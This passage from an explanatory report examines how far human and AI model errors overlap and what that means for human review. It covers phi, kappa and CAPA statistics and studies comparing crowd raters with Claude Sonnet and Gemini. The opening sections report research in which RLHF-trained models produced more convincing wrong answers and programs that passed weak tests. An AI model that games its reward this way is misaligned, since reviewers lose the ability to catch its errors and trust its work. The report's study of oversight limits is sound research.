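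Still, the critique does not refute all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and accuracy alone can't replace it, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch, as with the easy question in the invented example. They also did not retrain the programming model. Its inputs were cut off too, but only for about a third of the problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce more convincing errors when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so, and its models are small and old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reasonably treats the gap between reward and real quality as something to measure in each case, since a higher reward can accompany better, unchanged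 or worse performance.

### Training on answers that software can check

Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for being correct, and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so the arguments did not become more convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Although the models were right more often, overall approval rose only slightly or even fell. A reviewer of such a model would be less likely to accept its errors, but might also reject or recheck many correct answers.

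The programming results show that an automatic check is not enough by itself. The reward that produced misleading programs was also automatic, and it differed from the reward for correctness only in using the two simplest tests instead of all of them (34 on average). Errors that the two tests missed could survive training, just as errors that a rater misses can. A more complete set of tests removes more of these errors, but the remaining bugs will be ones the tests don't cover, and a reviewer who relies on similar tests will miss them too.

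### Hard to notice, but not necessarily human

Selection for approval favours errors that raters don't notice, which need not be errors that people would make themselves. The reading task is an example. Wen and colleagues measured false approval on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, and each question had only one wrong option, so the model had chosen the same one both times. People accepted it more often after RLHF, even though the mistake was no more human-like than before. Apart from chance, only a change in the model's arguments can explain why it had become easier to believe.

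Few people would invent statistics and attribute them to a passage the reader has in front of them. An evaluator who searched the passage would have found that the statistics weren't there, but evaluators had three minutes for a text that takes far longer to read. More time would help with errors like this, but it would do little for a rater who shares the misconception in the answer, like the teacher who believes in learning styles. The reward model is trained on which answer raters preferred, not on why they preferred it, so an answer that 70% of raters approve gets the same reward whether they believed the false claim or failed to check it.

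People other than the raters will later review the model's work. A pharmacist may immediately see a wrong dose that most crowd workers would accept, so the right reviewer can still easily catch an error that training did not remove. Training on approval makes review less effective mainly when reviewers have the same gaps in knowledge as the raters or take the same shortcuts.

Researchers could test whether RLHF also makes errors more human-like by giving the questions to people who have seen no model output, and checking whether their wrong answers match the model's more closely after tuning than before. A drop in the share of errors that people catch can't show this, because it would also occur if the model had only become better at presenting its mistakes.

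## How is overlap between human and model errors measured?

To measure how much a model's errors overlap with people's, researchers have a person and the model answer the same questions separately, then mark both sets against reference answers. In the invented example below, the person and the model each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
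| Person right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 items, and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 12 items, so the rate of joint error is 12%. If their errors were independent, the person would on average answer 20% of the model's 20 wrong items incorrectly, or 4 items.

An employer who relies on review would look first at the 20 items the model got wrong. The person answered 8 of them correctly, so his accuracy is 40% on the model's errors, compared with 90% on the items the model got right. Shi and colleagues reported this kind of figure for committees of three people, who scored 36.7%.

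Joint errors are hard to compare between studies because people and models that err often will share many errors by chance. If two parties each get 50% of items wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 25 of every 100 items on average. Researchers therefore also use statistics that correct for the overlap expected from the error rates alone.

### Phi and error consistency

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, one column for each party, with a one wherever that party was right. If both are right on $a$ items and wrong on $d$, and only one of them is right on the other $b$ and $c$ items, then

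$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{72 \cdot 12 - 8 \cdot 8}{1600} = 0.5$$

Overlap can be measured with the phi coefficient, which is about 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. Shi and colleagues found a phi of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare people with image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. They start from the share of items on which the two parties agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. In the table this is 84%. Two independent parties with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree on a share

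$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most there could be. Statisticians know the formula as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa, when the two accuracies are equal, as the share of items on which one party would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, to produce the overlap. For example, suppose the person and the model each get 20 of the 100 items wrong. If the model copied the person on 50 items and was independent on the rest, they would share 10 errors on the first 50 and 2 on the others, for a total of 12.

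Phi and kappa are equal when the person and the model are equally accurate, and both are harder to interpret when their accuracies differ. Suppose that a better model gets 95 of the 100 questions right, and that the person also gets the other 5 wrong. This is the worst possible overlap for review, since he doesn't know the answer to any question the model got wrong. Yet kappa is only 0.35 and phi 0.46, both lower than in the first example, where he knew the answer to 40% of the questions the model got wrong. The person makes 15 errors that the model doesn't, so the two can't agree on more than 85% of the questions, which limits kappa.

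Another hypothetical example shows how a low kappa can go with a large excess of joint errors. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, imagine a hospital that tests a model on 1,000 cases before adopting it. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of the cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so joint errors are 2.1 times as common as expected. Kappa is only 0.10, and the clinician is right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 90.5% of all cases. Someone who saw only kappa would probably not worry about the overlap, despite the alarming ratio.

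There are many more statistics of this kind. Kuncheva and Whitaker studied ten in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* and noted that diversity among programs has no generally accepted formal definition. The most useful figures for review are the chance that the model and the reviewer are both wrong on an item, and the reviewer's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong. Kappa and phi are better for measuring whether two parties find the same items hard.

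### Overlap from difficulty alone

A person and a model can find the same questions hard without sharing any false beliefs. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions are easy, and the person and the model each have a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. On the other 20, each has a 60% chance of being wrong. Within each group of questions, their errors are independent.

| | Items | Errors by each party | Expected joint errors |
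|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 8 |

Both parties are again 80% accurate, but they share 8 errors, whereas multiplying their overall error rates predicts 4. They agree on 76% of the items, so kappa is $(0.76 - 0.68)/0.32 = 0.25$. Analysing the two groups separately would give a kappa of 0 in each.

Software engineers worked out the general rule when they studied programs that fail together, as Knight and Leveson's did. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* traces the central idea to Eckhardt and Lee, who let the probability $\theta(x)$ that a randomly chosen program fails vary from one input $x$ to another. If two programs fail independently on each given input, the chance that both fail is

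$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

In the example, the mean of $\theta$ is 0.2 and its variance is 0.04, so the joint error rate is the squared mean plus the variance, 0.04 + 0.04, or 8%. Because a variance can't be negative, two parties with the same pattern of difficulty never have a joint error rate below the product of their individual error rates, and theirs is higher whenever some items are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers therefore have to assess how dependent the failures are, which is difficult.

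People and models may find different questions hard, however. If each found 20 questions hard, with none in common, they would share only 3 errors and kappa would be −0.06. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, as with the radiologist and the software, and here it is negative. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that kappa itself is a rescaled covariance, so it can't be used to distinguish shared difficulty from a shared misconception.

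Errors that two parties share because the items are difficult still get past review, but a second human checker can catch some of them. If the second person has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of the first within each group, the number of errors that all three parties make falls from 8 to 4.4. If a misconception that everybody holds had caused the 8 errors, the second person would catch none of them.

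Error rates alone don't show why a question is hard. If 60% of people believe something false, a question about it will look just as hard as a long calculation that 60% get wrong. Looking at which wrong answers people give can help tell the two apart.

### The same item or the same wrong answer

Error consistency treats all cases where a human and a model are both wrong alike, even when their wrong answers differ. But the difference affects whether a reviewer catches the error. Suppose he believes, as many people do, that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. He will probably notice the disagreement and look it up if the model's answer is Melbourne, but he has no reason to if the model's answer is also Sydney.

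On multiple-choice questions that both parties got wrong, researchers can count how often they chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this share as its main measure for comparing models. With four options, two parties picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time, or on 4 of the 12 joint errors in the first example. By comparison, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

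That paper calls such errors shared misconceptions, which is somewhat premature. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out that some wrong options are closer to correct than others. Someone who forgets only the last step of a calculation will arrive at one particular wrong number, and test writers often include that number for this reason. A person and a model that both choose it may have made the same slip without holding any false belief. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline, and comparing the model's wrong answers with those that people choose most often would be more informative.

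For numerical answers, researchers can compare the size and direction of the errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* does this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Two models' average errors on each item had a correlation of 0.83, but a few items with extreme answers inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64–0.67. Most of what reviewers read is ordinary prose, which has no comparably simple measure because somebody has to decide whether two wrong explanations contain the same mistake.

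### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), also uses the probability that a model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. If two models each drew an answer at random from their own probabilities, the chance of a match on one question would be

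$$\sum_i p_1(o_i)\, p_2(o_i)$$

where $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that they give to option $o_i$. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. When every question has $m$ options, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2)}{m - 1}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The division by $m - 1$ assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then combines observed and expected agreement in the same way as kappa.

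Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options, A and B. The first model gives A a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the second model gives it 70% and 60%. A is the right answer to the first question only. Both models prefer A on both questions, so they both get the first right and the second wrong, and their error consistency is 1. Under CAPA, their observed agreement is 0.61 and their expected agreement is 0.505, which gives a score of only 0.21.

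Much of that drop comes from uncertainty in the models' answers. Comparing the first model with itself gives 0.49 by the same calculation, because two random draws from an uncertain model often differ. CAPA reaches 1 only for models that are certain of their answers, so a pair can score higher just by becoming more confident.

People usually give one answer and no probabilities, but CAPA can still be used by assigning the chosen option a probability of 1. Suppose the questions in the first example had four options. CAPA would be 0.54 if the person and the model chose the same wrong option on all 12 joint errors, and 0.31 if they matched on only 4. Error consistency would be 0.5 in both cases.

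Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This was true in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

Greater confidence could have produced this trend, but the trend also appeared when the researchers ignored the probabilities and when they used plain error consistency. Another measure, the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no clear trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. However, the researchers averaged over models of all abilities, so this check doesn't show whether the trend persists among equally hard questions.

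The trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar tuning data. For example, the CAPA score between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the pretrained versions and 0.17 for the tuned ones. Goel and colleagues note that tuned models tend to be overconfident, which may explain some of that increase.

The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer, which is a reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Shared errors are probably part of the reason the vote scored lower,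 but weaker models can also outvote the best one.

None of this shows whether models are also becoming more like people. Their mistakes could become more similar to each other but less similar to human mistakes, and only a comparison with human answers can show whether that is happening.

### When errors are few

Error consistency works badly for a model that is nearly always right. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that kappa necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. If a model gets one item in 100 wrong, and a person who is 80% accurate also gets that item wrong, kappa is 0.08. A fall in kappa from one generation of models to the next may therefore mean only that the newer models make fewer errors, even if people share every error that remains.

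Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of results that are copied, regardless of the model's accuracy. But such a test is probably much harder than a reviewer's usual work, so an employer can't use its joint error rate to predict the number of errors in practice.

Small tests also give unreliable estimates. According to Klein and colleagues, even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide. For the 100 questions in the first example, the interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so the test could barely distinguish a kappa of 0.5 from the 0.25 that shared difficulty produced.

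Measuring rare joint errors takes even larger samples. Amoei and colleagues consider a rule under which a hospital adopts a model only when confident that joint errors are less than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

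### Which people, and whose answer key?

Researchers may compare a model with a single person, with each of several people in turn, or with their combined answer. Geirhos and colleagues argue for comparing individuals item by item, because averages discard information about which people failed on which items. For example, a majority vote counts an item as right even if 40% of people get it wrong.

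*More Accurate, Less Human* tested ten people on a visual task and found that kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with an average of 0.49. The strongest models scored 0.54–0.59 against the group, higher than the average between two people. According to the paper, matching an average of ten people could be easier than matching one person, whose answers contain more noise. Because individuals vary so much, a figure for people in general may be a poor guide to one particular reviewer.

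A faulty answer key can make correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of the 12 joint errors in the first example, and the person and the model both gave the right answer on those items. Correcting the key lowers kappa from 0.50 to 0.43. Before the correction, the 3 items would have looked like especially clear shared misconceptions, because the person and the model gave the same "wrong" answer.

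*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases like this among the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. On 160 of the questions, none of the 37 models tested chose the answer in the key. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option marked wrong, and in six of the seven the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The paper stresses that such cases are exceptional and that most of the key is right. Still, when nearly all models agree on an answer marked wrong, there is good reason to check the key.

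The opposite mistake is harder to find because it can't be detected with any statistic calculated from the table. If the person who wrote the key believes in learning styles, a teacher and a model that both endorse them will be marked right, and the item will count as a shared success.

### Answering and reviewing

All these measures compare people and models working separately, whereas a reviewer sees the model's answer before deciding. Seeing the answer can help, because someone who can't solve an equation may still be able to plug in the proposed solution and see that it fails. But it can also mislead the reviewer. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which physicians who saw incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. People's accuracy when working alone on questions the model gets wrong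 is therefore only a rough guide to how often they catch its errors as reviewers.

The order of work also matters when the model does the checking. Amoei and colleagues describe a later analysis of 58 cases from another trial. When the model answered after the clinician, its list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. So a person and a model whose errors are nearly independent when they answer separately may share many more errors once one has seen the other's answer.

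Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure overlap twice, first with clinicians who record a diagnosis without seeing the model's answer, and later with clinicians who use the model. The researchers know of no hospital that has published even the first measurement for its own cases.

The two measurements would help show whether a person misses the model's errors because he doesn't know the answers or because he defers to the model. In the first example, the person correctly answered, on his own, 8 of the 20 questions the model got wrong. If he caught only 3 of those 8 errors when he reviewed the model's answers, he probably knew enough to catch the other 5 but trusted the model or didn't check.

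## How often do people and current models fail on the same items?

On questions that are hard for both, lay people and a recent model are wrong together about a fifth of the time, far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. This estimate comes from Shi and colleagues, who put 3,957 questions from eight datasets to 416 people recruited through the paid-study website Prolific. The questions cover cultural knowledge, facts to look up, reasoning puzzles, users' preferences between chatbot replies, the safety of instructions to a household robot, fairness and deception.

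Three people answered each question without help, and another three answered it with each of two kinds of help from a model, for 35,613 judgements in all. The most common of the three answers counted as the committee's answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each answered every question alone five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its answer.

The table compares the unassisted committees with Sonnet. Shi and colleagues give the totals and the two cells where only the committee or only Sonnet was right, and the other two follow by subtraction.

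| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on

$$0.375 \times 0.347 \approx 0.130$$

or 13.0% of the questions. The actual 22.0% is 1.7 times as much, or about 870 questions where independence predicts about 515. People answered roughly 76% of the questions correctly where Sonnet was right, but only 36.7% where it was wrong. The results for Gemini were similar, with both parties wrong on 23.4% of the questions.

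### Is it only that some questions are harder?

Some of the excess must come from mixing easy datasets with hard ones. Shi and colleagues' results for each dataset, on 3,163 held-out test questions, allow an estimate of how much. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 20.9% of these questions. If their errors were independent, their overall error rates would imply 11.7%. Multiplying the two error rates within each dataset and combining the results gives about 13.4%, so differences in difficulty between datasets account for less than a fifth of the excess. Questions also vary in difficulty within each dataset, and this calculation can't separate the effect of that variation from the effect of shared misconceptions.

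Faulty answer keys may account for some more of the joint errors. Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset if at least 90% of its labels were correct, so as many as a tenth of the questions could have a wrong key. One robot instruction, to slice a potato without guidance, is labelled "refuse", which the researchers call debatable. They don't report how many labels are like this, but joint errors make up only 22% of the questions, so even a few per cent would matter.

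### A second model as the checker

Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlap more with each other (phi = 0.60) than people's errors do with models' (phi = 0.41), so an employer who replaces human reviewers with a second model may get a less independent check on the first.

Gemini and the human committees were almost equally accurate on the test questions, at 64.9% and 64.6%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right about 37% of the time and Gemini only about 24%. Shi and colleagues report that people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On all eight, people got some questions right that both models missed.

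Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, so this overlap can't come from a shared developer, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* identifies as one source. An exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that OpenAI's models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

Asking the same model again is a weak check on its answer. Ding analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, so on these questions getting the same answer again was little evidence that it was right.

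People and models make different errors, but this helps only if someone can tell when to trust the person. If a perfect judge chose between the committee and Sonnet on every question, accuracy would rise from 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human or model answers, with several rules for choosing between the two. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than if they had always used whichever of the two was more accurate.

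### How far the 22% applies elsewhere

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty possible datasets and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the 22.0% doesn't estimate how often people and models are both wrong in ordinary work. They rejected datasets most often because the model did too well on them. In work where a model is right 97% of the time, the person and the model can both be wrong on at most 3% of items. They might still be wrong together much more often than if their errors were independent, but the study included no such work, so it can't settle this.

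The people were Prolific workers who do tasks for AI developers, not professional reviewers. They were paid $15 for an estimated hour of work, and nothing suggests that they had special knowledge of the subjects. A specialist would probably correctly answer more of the questions that Sonnet gets wrong.

Web access also complicates the comparison. The models could search the web when answering questions from two of the factual datasets. Most instructions to human raters did not say whether searching was allowed, and the researchers don't know how many raters searched. Those who did would make fewer errors of their own, but they might also be misled by the same pages as the model.

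### What happens when people see the model's work?

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways for a model to help raters. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose one or wrote another. The answers appeared in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage raters from simply choosing the one it was most confident in. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could change any of the answers.

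Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But people did better on items the model got right and much worse on items it got wrong. The accuracy figures and changes in the table are from the study, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Comparison | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right (points) | Both wrong | Phi |
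|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, against Sonnet | 36.7% | | 22.0% | 0.39 |
| People with Sonnet's help | 20.6% | +7.3 | 27.6% | 0.62 |
| People alone, against Gemini | 36.2% | | 23.4% | 0.41 |
| People with Gemini's help | 21.8% | +11.5 | 28.6% | 0.68 |

With a model's help, people's errors became about as similar to that model's errors as another model's are. Overall accuracy barely changed with Sonnet's help and rose slightly with Gemini's, so a manager who measured only accuracy would not have noticed that reviewers now corrected about two-fifths fewer of the errors they were employed to correct.

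On the dataset about users' preferences, raters sometimes saw both the right answer and a wrong one that Sonnet had ranked first. When they chose a listed answer in these cases, they chose the right one only 16% of the time, although they couldn't see the ranking. Sonnet's reasons may have influenced their choices, or the wrong answers may have looked better to people too. On the cultural questions, Gemini's method left people little to do. It filled in 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

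People who rely on a model's help can also make mistakes that the model avoids. In one case, three raters had to name a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the raters saw its smaller questions and partial answers, not its conclusion. Each rater started from a different name that Gemini had filled in, and they arrived at three different wrong directors.

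### Did the help cause the change?

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate Prolific studies and have no record that they assigned people at random, so they call the comparison observational. The raters who had help may have differed from those who didn't. Lower general ability can't explain the pattern, though, because a weaker group should also have done worse on the questions the model got right, and both groups with help did better on those.

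The effects of different search access are harder to rule out. The models that helped raters could not search the web, but the comparison models could on two datasets, so Sonnet's suggestions were sometimes worse than the answers in the comparison. On the questions that required looking up facts, people with Sonnet's help scored 26.3 points lower than people alone. These were only 300 of the 3,957 questions, but they lowered the pooled accuracy by about 2 points, more than the whole decline from 62.5% to 61.7%.

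When Shi and colleagues scored each rater separately and gave the eight datasets equal weight, accuracy on the model's errors still fell by 12.6 points with Sonnet's help and 10.8 points with Gemini's. The drop in corrections therefore doesn't depend on one large dataset or on voting in committees. Its exact size is uncertain, but its direction seems fairly secure, at least for these two methods.

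The researchers found and corrected two problems in their own data that had skewed the comparison. In an early version, some of the unassisted committees had about seven members instead of three, which made people without help look better than they were. Later, the program that read the answers to the cultural questions rejected 25.8% of the unassisted ones because of their format, but only 0.08% of those given with Gemini's help. This difference in rejection rates accounted for most of the help's apparent benefit on that dataset. The researchers have not published the individual ratings, so others can't repeat the analysis.

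### Earlier comparisons by the same group

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had compared people with a weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on 1,886 questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They left out 300 questions on which the model was nearly always right, used some of the rest to set up their methods, and tested the methods on the other 952. On the test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the majority answer of the human raters scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, compared with 12.7% in the later study.

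People and GPT-5-mini were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, the same share as for people and Sonnet. Because people were wrong on half of all the questions, they and GPT-5-mini would both be wrong on nearly 16% if their errors were independent. Their errors were therefore less closely related than those of people and Sonnet. The share of useful corrections was smaller with GPT-5-mini mainly because people found the questions so hard and so corrected few of the model's errors.

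Xu and colleagues took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed raters its two most likely answers, with explanations. On the test portion, raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

This may be partly because people did badly on these questions without help, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The model also had low confidence in its answers, so its second suggestion was more likely to be right than on an ordinary question. Shi and colleagues used questions on which the model could be wrong with high confidence, which is probably closer to what most reviewers face. Reviewers can seldom tell from fluent output which sentences the model had low confidence in.

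Both groups built on an earlier fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues (2026). According to Shi and colleagues, raters in that experiment were better at following the model when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong if they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. This is plausible, because raters who have no verdict to adopt must reach their own. The model still chooses the evidence, however, so a one-sided selection could mislead them. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and the two later studies did not test whether the result holds for others.

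### Do models choose the wrong answers that students choose?

For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and at least 5% of them had got it wrong. On average, 60.5% of students had answered correctly.

The researchers gave the questions to ten models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. When the prompt listed all four options and the model picked a letter, its wrong answers matched the students' most popular wrong option 49–59% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. The match rate fell to 39–44% in a second format, where the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each option's text without showing it the options together.

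People who get a question wrong don't all choose the most popular wrong option either, so 59% is more human-like than it sounds. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so a student who gets the question wrong picks the most popular one only 46% of the time. If many of the real questions were like this, a model that reached 59% would pick the most popular wrong option more often than an ordinary student who was wrong.

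Larger models made fewer errors, but a somewhat larger share of those errors matched the students' most common wrong answer. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and chose that answer on 51.6% of them, or about 919 questions. The largest got 435 wrong and chose it on 59.3%, or about 258. A student checking the largest model's answers would encounter far fewer shared mistakes, though each of the model's mistakes would be slightly more likely to look right to the student.

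The matches don't prove shared misconceptions, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. The models also date from 2024, and current ones would probably get most of these questions right. Researchers would need many more questions to find out whether the few remaining errors still match the wrong answers students choose most often.

### Everyday situations and coloured grids

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* compared 46 models with 142 people on short descriptions of everyday events, such as the soup and stove problems. People were right 71% of the time. Google's small Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers most closely matched theirs, was right 61% of the time. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. The match was weaker on individual questions, but in 15 of the 22 combinations, the model agreed with individual people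 as well as they agreed with each other.

Boredom and guessing don't fully explain the low human scores. When a second group of 70 people were retested later in the session on some of the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their errors and sometimes defended them. Some errors were nearly universal. When a description put coffee on a table and had someone turn on the stove, 79% of people correctly said the coffee would get colder. When it put stew on the table instead, less than 1% said the stew would get colder. Almost any human checker would approve a model's wrong answer about the stew, at least if they gave it no more thought than the participants did.

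The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, and were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often made. In this task, a reviewer checking a better model would therefore have fewer human-like errors to miss.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines separately whether people and models make the same kinds of mistake and whether they make them on the same items. It uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers had answers from more than 1,700 people and ran two open models, one at three levels of reasoning effort.

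To identify what had gone wrong, they started from a short computer program that solved the puzzle and had a language model propose small changes to it. They counted a changed program as a possible explanation of a mistake if it produced exactly the same wrong grid as the person or model. They found such a program for about half of the human errors and 52–63% of the models' errors.

Both people and models tended to choose rules that were simpler than the correct one, and some of these rules fitted only part of the evidence. In one puzzle, the solver had to colour the odd shape out red and the rest blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which happened to be correct in the first two examples but not in the third. Using the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for both people and models.

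However, people and models tended to make these mistakes on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30–0.34, while the correlations between models were 0.49–0.82. Some of the correlations between models compare the same model at two levels of effort, which probably inflates the upper end of that range. Still, even the lowest correlation between models was clearly higher than the highest between a model and people.

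This evidence suggests that people could still be useful for checking a model's answers to puzzles even though they make the same kinds of mistakes, because they often make them on different puzzles. A person might notice that a colour rule fails in the third example of one puzzle but miss the same kind of error in the next.

LeGris and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers did so fairly reliably for models that were less accurate than people, but not for those that were more accurate. This is compatible with the result on everyday problems, where better models were less human-like, because the classifiers looked only at errors, while the everyday comparison counted right and wrong answers on every question. A better model can avoid most human mistakes and still make human-like ones when it fails. The evidence that better models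 fail in human-like ways is thin, since it comes from 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models had failed at least once.

### Why do the results differ?

How often people and models fail on the same items depends heavily on the type of task, even within one study. The next table uses Shi and colleagues' test questions from the five largest datasets that don't involve deception. The last column is calculated from their results.

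| Task | Questions | People right | Sonnet right | People right where Sonnet was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 53% |
| Instructions to a household robot | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 46% |
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 40% |
| Which reply a user preferred | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 36% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 22% |
| All eight datasets | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 37% |

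The last column depends heavily on how well people do in general, so it doesn't rank the tasks by how much the errors overlap. People corrected few of Sonnet's errors on the reasoning puzzles partly because they got most of the puzzles wrong. They corrected a larger share on the robot instructions, but their accuracy there still fell from 84.7% overall to 46% where Sonnet was wrong. People's and Sonnet's errors were more strongly correlated on this task (phi of about 0.57) than on any of the other four.

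Human and model errors overlapped least on users' preferences (phi of about 0.18). People, who didn't have the earlier part of the conversation, picked the reply the user had preferred 46.1% of the time, while guessing would do so about half the time. Errors that are close to random don't overlap much with any others, but a reviewer who makes them can't be relied on to correct the model.

People were generally more cautious than Sonnet about the robot instructions. Across most of them, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe instructions, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted only 1 that Sonnet refused. People's caution helps when the model is too permissive, but a model that refused too much would need a different kind of reviewer.

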